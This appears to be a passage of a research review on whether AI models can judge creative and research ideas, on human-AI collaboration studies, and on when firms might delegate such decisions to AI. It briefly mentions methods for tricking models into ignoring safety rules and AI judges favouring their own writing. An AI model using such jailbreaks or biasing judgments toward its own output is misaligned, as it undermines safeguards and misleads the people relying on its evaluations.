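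Agreement with people also doesn't show that a model is right. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.5 with a panel's, and the panel's ratings correlate at 0.5 with later sales. The model's own correlation with sales could then be anything from −0.5 to 1, and only sales data can show where it falls. It would be 0.25 if the model's ratings contained no information about sales beyond what the panel's ratings contain. A model that disagreed with the panel only where the panel was wrong could predict sales perfectly.

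### Choosing between safety proposals

Some fields have no outcomes to check, so expert opinion is the best available standard. One is AI safety research, where a project's value may depend on risks from systems that don't exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) created a test called *TASTE* for this field.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Each model had to identify which proposal that researcher preferred.

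Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's choice 60% of the time. The lowest-scoring model scored about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually produce a score between about 40% and 60%, and almost every model scored in that range. Baig and colleagues estimate that other safety researchers would match the choice 77% of the time.

Models with strong general ability don't seem to be automatically good at judging proposals the way researchers do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on *TASTE*. The test is short, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

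The human figure of 77% applies only to clear cases. Before any discussion, and at all levels of confidence, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgments made after a discussion and with strong confidence, and it rose further when the team required a wide gap in scores. The models judged the same clear cases, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show that a single researcher would beat a model on a typical pair of proposals.

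Readers commenting on *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong raised the related objection that the researchers had discussed their judgments with a colleague, while the models had not. The *TASTE* team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 had used little text to reason and had no web search. Fable 5 does score higher with more reasoning, rising from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

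A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. If safety researchers' ratings predict results as weakly as the ratings Si and colleagues collected, a model could match them perfectly and still choose poor projects. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its correct answers come from conference reviewers' opinions of how sound the work was.

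### Predicting results that researchers already know

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods with the same goal from conference papers, such as two ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the benchmarks in the published experiments. At least one method in each test pair was newer than GPT-4.1's training data, so the model could not have memorized the answer.

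Without special training, models such as GPT-4.1 and o3 did about as well as guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and their results, and let it search older papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. Counting only the best expert on each topic, picked after the scores were known, raised the experts' accuracy to 60%.

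The comparison with experts is small, since those percentages amount to 29 pairs against 22, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. But the scoring was stricter for the model, which judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random both times would score 25%, so the untrained models may have been better at judging ideas than their scores suggest.

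Mathematical complexity often misled experts into choosing the worse method. The trained model made this mistake much less often. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not mislead the model.

The model had to be trained on past results. When the researchers trained it on its own written reasoning instead, its accuracy was only 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to much smaller models.

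Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 35 unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' study, including some written by AI. It picked the better idea in 63.6% of pairs. If the pairs were typical, that corresponds to an *r* of about 0.4. Though far from perfect, the system would then be a useful filter for AI's research ideas, which experts had judged badly from the proposals alone.

Models from 2026 can, to some extent, tell which ideas are good without special training. Bansal and colleagues had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, on tasks such as predicting taxi fares. Five models then predicted the score each change would produce. The researchers dropped failed runs, which left 269 ideas to analyze.

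| Model | Correlation with actual results | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.36 | 69% |

By the selection formula, a firm would get about 70% of the gain available from the best idea if it followed Opus 5.5's top choice, but only about 36% if it followed Kimi K3's. So the choice of judge matters a lot, even among models released in the same year.

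These correlations are probably higher than a firm would see. The researchers wanted a wide range of outcomes, so they asked for half the ideas to make the score worse. A firm's ideas are all meant to help, so the differences between them are usually smaller and harder to predict. If outcomes varied half as much and the errors stayed the same size, Opus 5.5's correlation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.44.

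Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. The results explained 94% of the variation in Opus 5.5's predictions for a task about detecting toxic comments, but only 39% for one about identifying dog breeds. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure ranged from 2% to 81%. A model's good record in one area is therefore weak evidence that it will judge well in another, even within machine learning.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the result by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This doesn't matter for ranking ideas, but it could lead a firm to reject an expensive idea that would have paid for itself. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether experts would have predicted the results better.

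Even a measured outcome can be a poor guide to quality. *TastyBench* asked models which research papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of good research.

The models probably did better on experiments than on safety proposals because machine learning has a large public record of which methods beat which others, and a model can learn from it. Safety research has no such record for its most important questions. Products fall in between because sales are measurable but also depend on price, marketing and competitors. A short description of an idea contains little of that information, so a model probably won't predict sales as accurately as it predicts the result of a training run.

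### Biases in AI judges

AI judges also make systematic mistakes unrelated to an idea's quality, some of them caused by the order in which they see two ideas. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two safety proposals, the probability a model gave to its preferred one changed by as much as 25 percentage points. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers removes the direct effect. But the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worse after averaging, so this sensitivity may be a sign of generally weak judgment.

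Models can also mistake an idea that closely follows the request for a good one. In some of the pairs in *TASTE*, both proposals responded to the same question, and the models often focused on how well each answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 of them. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, well above its overall 60%. A firm could try showing an AI judge the ideas without the request that produced them.

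AI judgments also depend on how much detail the model is given. Wen and colleagues' trained system slightly favored longer descriptions. When they tested GPT-4.1 without this training, providing only the abstracts of related papers made it favor older methods, and its accuracy was 38.8%. Accuracy rose to 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. A model may therefore judge an idea much less accurately from a pitch alone than with the evidence behind it.

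If a firm uses the same model to write ideas and choose among them, the model might favor its own work. Earlier studies cited by Bansal and colleagues found that AI judges rate their own writing higher, although part of the effect disappears after accounting for the quality of the writing and of the judge. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias in their own experiment. Models' predictions for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' predictions for the same ideas, and the data rule out a bias much above 0.08.

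That is reassuring for experiments with a measured score, but it may not apply to stories or product pitches. Predicting a score requires working out what the program will do, whereas a model's rating of a story can simply favor a familiar style, and the model's own style is presumably the most familiar. Until someone tests this directly on creative work, it would be sensible to use a different company's model as the judge, or to remove differences in style first by having every idea rewritten, as Hu and colleagues did.

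### Picking a shortlist instead of a winner

A weak judge is much more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing the winner. Suppose a judge with an *r* of 0.5 picks the ten most promising of 100 ideas, and a firm tests all ten thoroughly enough to find the best. That idea should be about 2.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.25 if the firm built the judge's top-scored idea without testing and 2.51 if it tested all 100. The shortlisted ideas are better as a group, by about 0.9 standard deviations, but they still vary nearly as much as the full set, so testing can find one well above the group's average.

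Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *AI Research Preference Models*. Their AI agent could generate many more solutions to machine-learning problems than it could run, so they added a model to choose which ones to try. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when that model judged from the plans, the code and earlier results, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments. The gains are modest, but the pilots account for two-fifths of them, which suggests that even a small, partial test adds information that reading a proposal can't provide.

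## When does working with AI improve people's creative work?

People usually do better creative work with AI than without it. But on average, a person and an AI together do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The result depends on the task and on whether the person can tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. Most of the detailed evidence comes from studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024.

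### Better than the person, or better than both?

Suppose a designer working alone produces ideas that score 50 points, an AI alone scores 70, and the two together score 62. A study that compares the designer with and without AI will show a 12-point gain, but one that also tests the AI alone will show that the pair scored eight points lower than the AI. Researchers call a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and use "synergy" only when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

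Most studies of creative work measure whether AI improves people's work. Holzner and colleagues found a gain of 0.27 across 21 comparisons with 2,798 participants, though the data are compatible with a gain anywhere from 0.02 to 0.53. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a later meta-analysis of 44 studies, found a gain of 0.54, with a range from 0.27 to 0.81. The ranges overlap, so the two results don't really conflict. The later estimate may be too high, because the meta-analysis found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

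The best evidence on synergy covers all kinds of work, including medical diagnosis. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older AI that does not generate text or images. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and adds them to the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for generative AI only, up to October 2026.

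| Meta-analysis | Work covered | Pair against person alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzner and colleagues | Creative | 0.27 | Not measured |
| *Uneven Gains* | Creative | 0.54 | Not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | All kinds | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | All kinds | 0.53 | −0.35 |

An effect of −0.35 means the pair would still beat its stronger member about 40% of the time. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone, and without eight unusual ones the effect shrinks to −0.20.

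The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI pair. Researchers compare the pair with either the person or the AI alone, whichever has the higher measured average, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be a little too high. If the person and the AI were equally good and each average came from 50 observations, the benchmark would be about 0.08 standard deviations too high. That can't explain a loss of 0.35, but it could hide a small gain in creative work, where people and AI often score about the same.

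Creative work seems to suit partnerships better than other work. The 2024 analysis compared tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options with tasks in which they created something open-ended. Pairs lost 0.27 on the choices and gained 0.19 on the creative tasks. The gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often takes both a good idea, which the person supplies, and a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well.

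### Why a pair can do worse than one of its members

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more than the kind of task. In the 2024 analysis, pairs scored 0.46 higher than their stronger member when the person was better, and 0.54 lower when the AI was better. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of cases, so Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

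They illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same kind of AI advice for different tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time for birds and 88% for reviews. People using the AI came close to that limit with the birds, but with the reviews they overruled it so poorly that they did worse than the AI alone.

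This is a warning for creative work, since newer models outscore ordinary people on many of the tasks in earlier sections. The small gain for creative tasks in the 2024 analysis may partly reflect that AI was weaker than people at the time. The 2026 update found that people alone and AI alone performed more similarly on creative tasks than on decisions, but it draws on peer-reviewed papers, which mostly lag behind the latest models because of the time review takes.

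People and a strong AI can still do better together than either does alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. However, these questions had right answers, and a wrong answer is probably easier to notice than a dull story.

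### Consultants and product developers

Two large experiments tested professionals on realistic work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. About half had to invent and develop new products. The others had to solve a business problem using company data and interviews. The researchers chose this problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. In each group, some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts.

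| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the product tasks, consultants with AI also worked about 25% faster. On the business problem, AI made their answers more coherent but less often correct, so a manager who judged by the writing would have preferred the least accurate group. The difference between 71% and 60% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson helped people catch the AI's mistakes. This was a single problem, and a current model might well solve it. But consultants could not easily see in advance that AI would help with one assignment and hurt with the other, and a better model would only change which assignments it helps with and which it hurts.

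Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran a one-day experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. Between May and July 2024, the participants developed solutions to real problems in their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. Half of the groups had a tool based on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July). Experts who didn't know who had used AI then rated the solutions.

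Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. The 0.15 difference between pairs with and without AI was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long, but the extra length doesn't seem to explain the gain. Among solutions written without AI, length was unrelated to quality. Participants also first listed five short ideas, and those lists were already better when made with AI.

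AI did not help people choose from those lists. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random choice. Participants with AI still developed better ideas because their lists were better to start with. The researchers suggest that AI's agreeable responses may weaken people's judgment, or that people know an idea less well if they didn't think of it themselves.

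Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding solution. About 15% of their solutions reached the top tenth, compared with 6% for individuals without AI. The paper describes this as a synergy between teamwork and AI, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the 15% rate does not differ significantly from the rates for pairs without AI (about 9.5%) or individuals with AI (about 8%).

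The experiment also cannot show synergy in Vaccaro and colleagues' sense, because nobody rated what GPT-4 would have produced alone. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solution, so the professionals may have improved what the AI wrote or submitted it largely unchanged.

### One adviser, 640 businesses

Experts' ratings of a proposal are only forecasts of how it will perform. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured revenue and profits instead. They recruited 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms, and gave a random half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Owners could ask the adviser anything, from how to motivate staff to what to put on a menu, and it answered each question with three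 to five practical suggestions.

Over the next two months, the adviser had no clear effect on average. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The gain for strong businesses is uncertain on its own, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

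In the 2024 draft, the researchers suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the published paper, they find that neither the questions nor the advice explains the difference. The difference seems to come from which suggestions the owners chose to carry out.

To see how this could happen, suppose that of five suggestions, one would raise profits by 15%, one would cut them by 10% and three would change nothing. Someone who follows one at random gains 1% on average, too little for a survey to detect. Someone who usually picks the good one gains a lot, while someone drawn to the bad one would do better without an adviser. Two months of self-reported revenue is a noisy measure, but this is the only one of these experiments in which people bore the consequences of the ideas they chose.

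### A person or an AI as partner

In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. The partners took turns suggesting unusual uses for objects and writing short stories.

Human-AI pairs came up with about 12 uses per object, compared with 10 for human pairs, according to *Q&A*, McAuliffe's (2026) interview with two of the researchers for Penn State University. The AI's ideas averaged about 13 words, while people's averaged three. The human-AI pairs also seemed more original at first, but not after the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and the gap grew as the session went on. People's own answers were also better when they worked with another person.

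According to the university's summary, human pairs "tended to be more creative". That is a fair description of the ideas as a set, but the result for each idea's originality is closer to a tie, since removing AI's advantage doesn't show a human one. The study also compared human partners with AI partners, so it doesn't show that people would have done better alone than with AI.

PsyPost also describes an experiment with 202 German university students in which pairs of people were more original than students who used ChatGPT or Google. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, one person with AI matched two people, but participants could use the AI however they liked. Lai and colleagues' participants had to alternate with it, so they couldn't ask for 30 ideas and keep the best two. A second person also costs a second salary, so a firm could reasonably accept slightly less varied ideas from one employee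 with AI.

Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with AI. That is plausible, but *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) reports a similar experiment that found no link between saying you had left the thinking to an AI partner and being less original. It did find that link when the partner was a person.

### Does AI help beginners or experts more?

Both meta-analyses of creative work found larger gains for people without expertise. In Holzner and colleagues' data, AI raised laypeople's scores by 0.65 and made almost no difference to people from universities or business. But six of the seven comparisons involving laypeople come from a single paper, which used GPT-3.5, so the result could reflect that paper's tasks or model as much as expertise. The same paper probably also helps explain why people gained 0.59 from GPT-3.5 but only 0.09 from the more capable GPT-4.

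Field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more. Tunguz, an investor who summarized the first version of the consulting study, reports that weaker consultants improved by 43% and stronger ones by 17%. Those figures overstate the difference because they compare consultants with their own earlier scores, and people who scored badly through bad luck would tend to improve the next time even without AI. At Procter & Gamble, employees who regularly developed products gained 0.43 from AI and those who rarely did gained 0.32, so that experiment doesn't show that beginners benefit more. In the Kenyan experiment, weaker businesses did worse with AI.

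What people had to do with the AI's output probably explains much of this. A consultant writing a product proposal can hand in a paragraph from GPT-4 almost unchanged, so even a weak writer ends up with good prose. Otis and colleagues point out that a business owner who gets advice from AI has to choose which advice to follow, and then needs skill and money to carry it out. On this reading, AI narrows the gap between people when its text is the finished product, and widens it when the text is only a list of options.

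Effort may matter as well as skill. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online task sites gained less from AI than other participants. Most of these workers are laypeople, the group expected to gain the most, but they have little reason to spend time improving an answer.

### Who goes first, and who checks

Seeing an AI's ideas before coming up with your own could help or hurt. As described earlier, writers who received a story idea from GPT-4 tended to stay close to it. But *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* found that people did better after seeing highly creative ideas. Good examples may broaden people's sense of what is possible, whereas people may just build on an ordinary suggestion.

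Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026) draws on a classroom experiment by Brian Uzzi and recommends asking AI how to approach a problem rather than for answers. There is still little evidence on whether people should come up with their own ideas before or after using AI. But it takes a team only ten minutes to write down its ideas before opening a chatbot, and this gives the team some ideas that the AI has not influenced.

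The evidence is somewhat better for dividing the work, so that the person and the AI handle different parts instead of both attempting the whole. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had only three experiments that did this, too few to show an effect. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with larger gains over the person alone and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so dividing the work is worth trying but is not yet an established rule. The Procter & Gamble results suggest one way to do it, in which AI helps produce the list of ideas and people compare them without it.

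People also need a way to learn when the AI is wrong, and explanations alone may not provide it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Human–AI pairs did better than the better of the two alone when people received both the AI's explanations and feedback on how their decisions turned out, but worse when they received explanations without feedback. A fluent explanation can make a bad suggestion more convincing, and someone who never learns the outcome has no reason to become more careful.

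This condition is hard to meet in creative work. A person classifying birds can learn the right answer in seconds, but a product developer may wait two years for sales figures and never find out how the rejected ideas would have done. Small tests with real customers would provide some of that feedback much sooner.

### What happens when the AI is gone?

People can produce better work with AI without getting better at the work themselves. To tell whether they have improved, researchers have to take the AI away and compare them with people who never used it. Two parallel experiments with 1,100 participants did this for both producing and refining ideas. Some participants got ordinary AI answers, some got coach-like guidance, and others got no help. AI help could raise creativity while people had it, but it seemed to hinder their independent work afterwards.

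However, the finding that people improve after seeing very creative ideas suggests that the effect may depend on whether people study the AI's suggestions or let them replace their own thinking. The loss of variety described earlier may also continue after people stop using AI.

This evidence doesn't show what years of using AI would do. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their figures don't cover learning or skill retention, and cite a high school mathematics experiment in which AI without safeguards harmed learning. A student who skips exercises misses practice, and a junior designer who never drafts their own first ideas may too. But the designer may also get through many more projects and learn from those. We can't tell from a one-hour experiment which effect is larger.

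### A famous result to ignore

In late 2024, an MIT doctoral student posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that, among more than 1,000 scientists in a large company's materials laboratory, those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists supposedly gained most because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. The paper attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to show AI improving real innovation at scale.

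In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Readers can allow for a small sample or a biased judge, but if nobody can vouch for where a paper's data came from, they can't learn anything about AI from its figures.

The paper adds nothing to the Kenyan evidence, though it remains tempting to cite because its story matches that experiment, with skilled people gaining most because they choose well. Articles written before May 2025 may still repeat the 44% figure, so the source of any similar claim about AI and scientific discovery is worth checking.

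## Which creative decisions can be left to AI?

A company can reasonably let AI make a creative decision when it has an easy and reliable way to catch bad choices, or when it can easily undo them. It should be more careful when people disagree about what counts as good, or when nobody will find out how the rejected ideas would have done. Keeping a person in charge isn't always safer, because AI already produces more than people can read, and approval from someone who hasn't read the work offers very little protection.

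### Prediction and judgment

Choosing an idea means working out what will happen if we pursue it and how much that outcome is worth to us. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) calls the first task prediction and the second judgment. Its example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose a model puts the chance of fraud at 5%. If a fraud costs the bank $200 and refusing an honest customer costs it $20, approving the payment has an expected cost of $10 and refusing it $19, so the bank should approve. If refusing an honest customer costs only $5, the expected cost of refusing falls to $4.75, so the bank should refuse, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 5%.

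Creative decisions work the same way. A publisher who knew exactly how many copies a novel would sell and what critics would say about it would still have to decide how many sales a good review is worth.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that cheaper prediction usually makes judgment more valuable. People who can't tell one case from another have to treat them all alike, often by taking the safe option, so they gain little from judging what each case is worth. That judgment becomes more useful once predictions let them tell the cases apart.

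In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgment into two skills. Payoff judgment is knowing which action suits a situation, and opportunity judgment is noticing that something could be improved. In their model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable. Suppose a designer spots another improvement with probability *g* each time and stops after failing to spot one. The designer makes *g*/(1 − *g*) improvements on average, which is one if *g* is 0.5 and four if it is 0.8. If AI raises the value of each improvement from $10 to $20, a designer with a *g* of 0.5 gains $10 on average and one with a *g* of 0.8 gains $40. Payoff judgment usually becomes more valuable too, but not if the tool makes people put in much less effort.

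### Can a model learn judgment?

This argument is reassuring only if judgment remains a human skill. The 2019 paper assumes that it does, because AI at the time had almost no way to work out what people value. But it notes that people can build judgment into a machine once they know the best action in each situation, as they do for self-driving cars. The 2025 paper treats generative AI as supplying some of both kinds of judgment.

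Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach a model which research is worth doing. They trained it on about 720,000 pairs of scientific papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. The trained model picked the more-cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, compared with 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the period its training pairs covered. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, though its training data may have revealed which older papers became highly cited.

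In the economists' terms, the model learned to predict other people's judgments. That may be enough for a user who has a large record of those judgments and is happy to follow them. But the model's predictions don't show whether a field cites the right papers. For example, a fashionable method may get hundreds of citations even though a careful paper with only ten citations shows that it doesn't work.

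Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, say a decision needs human judgment when nobody can describe its aim precisely enough to code. Tong and colleagues could train their model because they had chosen an aim a computer can count, citations, but someone still has to judge whether that is the right aim.

### Cheap ideas move the bottleneck

When ideas become easy to produce, checking them and choosing among them become the slow steps. Gusev and Bernal Neira found this in the experiment described earlier, in which they told AI agents to make progress on a topic or field and not stop. They paid $800 a month for subscriptions, and within weeks the agents had produced enough material for 45 potential papers and proposals for eight programs of laboratory work. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could read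 in a week.

Checking all 53 items would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months, if each took three days. The three-day figure is a guess, and probably too low for a careful check of a long proof.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger test, covering more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much developers produced after adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

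| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. If both count equally and each starts at 1, their type of model gives

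output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI's output and H is human effort. Doubling A alone raises the final output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26%, whereas doubling both A and H doubles it.

The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and developers may be putting more changes into each release. But evidence from app stores also suggests that much of the extra code isn't reaching users. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

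According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises looking for the steps where people spend too much time and asking whether AI can help there. A firm that already has more ideas than it can evaluate would gain very little from using AI to generate more.

### Who chooses from 1,000 ideas?

Suppose an AI has produced 1,000 ideas for a firm, and ten are excellent. An AI judge shortlists 100, including six of the ten. A human reviewer would recognize every excellent idea but wrongly approve 5% of the others. The firm could let the AI decide, have the reviewer read everything, or have the reviewer choose from the shortlist.

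| Who decides | Ideas the person reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | The top-ranked idea is excellent about 27% of the time |
| Person | 1,000 | The person approves about 60 ideas, 10 of them excellent |
| Person, from AI's shortlist | 100 | The person approves about 11 ideas, 6 of them excellent |

The 27% figure rests on the assumption that scores and quality follow bell curves. Under that assumption, the scores of a judge that catches six of the ten correlate with true quality at about *r* = 0.56.

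At ten minutes an idea, the shortlist cuts the person's review time from about 167 hours to about 17. It also makes the person's approvals more reliable, because the AI has already removed about 45 weak ideas that the person would have approved by mistake. This gain in reliability depends on the AI and the person making different mistakes.

However, the person never sees the other four excellent ideas. That may not matter to a firm that will build one product, since it still has six to choose from, but it should matter a lot to a foundation that wants to fund every excellent applicant. The loss is worse if the four ideas have something in common. For example, if the AI rejects whatever looks strangest, the firm loses a whole type of idea.

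It is hard to find out what the AI has missed. If the person read a random 100 of the 900 rejected ideas, they would have only a 38% chance of seeing even one of the four. It may be more useful to reserve ten places on the shortlist for ideas that a different company's model ranked highly.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a project in which AI chose which research proposals to fund. Research agents competed for computing time. A person, called the mayor, decided what each call for proposals asked for, which groups of agents to invite, what the judges should look for and how much computing time was available. The agents submitted about 150 proposals over several calls. Three AI judges scored them for method, value and boldness, and a few dozen received funding. No person took part between the opening of a call and the first project reports.

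One funded group reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing, but not all the other groups that tested the idea agree. The project shows that AI can run the whole selection process, but it gives little evidence about whether AI selects well, because nobody has compared the judges' choices with a human panel's and the papers have had no outside review. The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower than the other two judges on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether the agents proposed few bold ideas or the judge was too harsh.

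### When is a decision worth a person's time?

Suppose an AI makes the wrong decision with probability *a* and a person does so with probability *h*. A mistake costs L, and having a person decide costs *c* in staff time. Leaving the decision to AI is cheaper on average if

(*a* − *h*) × L < *c*

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a person is wrong 6% of the time, and a human decision costs $50, a firm should delegate whenever a mistake costs less than $1,250. Delegating can therefore make sense even when a person would decide better, as Agrawal and colleagues also concluded in a 2018 paper. If the AI is at least as accurate as the person, the firm needs a reason other than accuracy to pay for a human decision.

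Under the formula, a decision is easier to delegate when *a* or *L* is small. A reliable checker lowers *a* because it catches mistakes before anyone acts on them, so the agents that solved famous mathematical problems could safely try hundreds of bad ideas. *L* stays small when mistakes can be reversed. An online shop can show a new slogan to 1% of its visitors and withdraw it within an hour, but a drug company can't recover the years it spends on the wrong compound.

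A firm needs feedback from outcomes to estimate *a* and *h*. But firms rarely get it for the ideas they reject, so a publisher may never discover that its AI reader turns down good novels. People also have to agree on the aim before they can call a decision wrong. In the experiment described earlier, trained writers and general readers often preferred different passages, so an AI editor that pleased one group would disappoint the other.

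Automating a decision also means setting its goal in advance. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) warn that this makes fully automated systems brittle when the stakes are high. In an unforeseen case, a person can reconsider what matters, while an automated system will probably keep applying its old instructions.

### The case for delegating more

Much of the evidence against AI's judgment comes from older models and may not apply to newer ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, such as analyzing data and fitting models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 22%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 65%.

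A firm that rejected AI for a task in the spring should therefore test it again, but shouldn't assume that AI's judgment has improved as quickly as its technical skill. Several of the strongest models of mid-2026 still scored close to chance when choosing between safety proposals.

The other argument for delegation is that people are poor selectors too. In controlled trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. Reviewers of the same paper also agree only weakly with each other. AI should be compared with these reviewers, and one that missed half of the errors would do better than they did.

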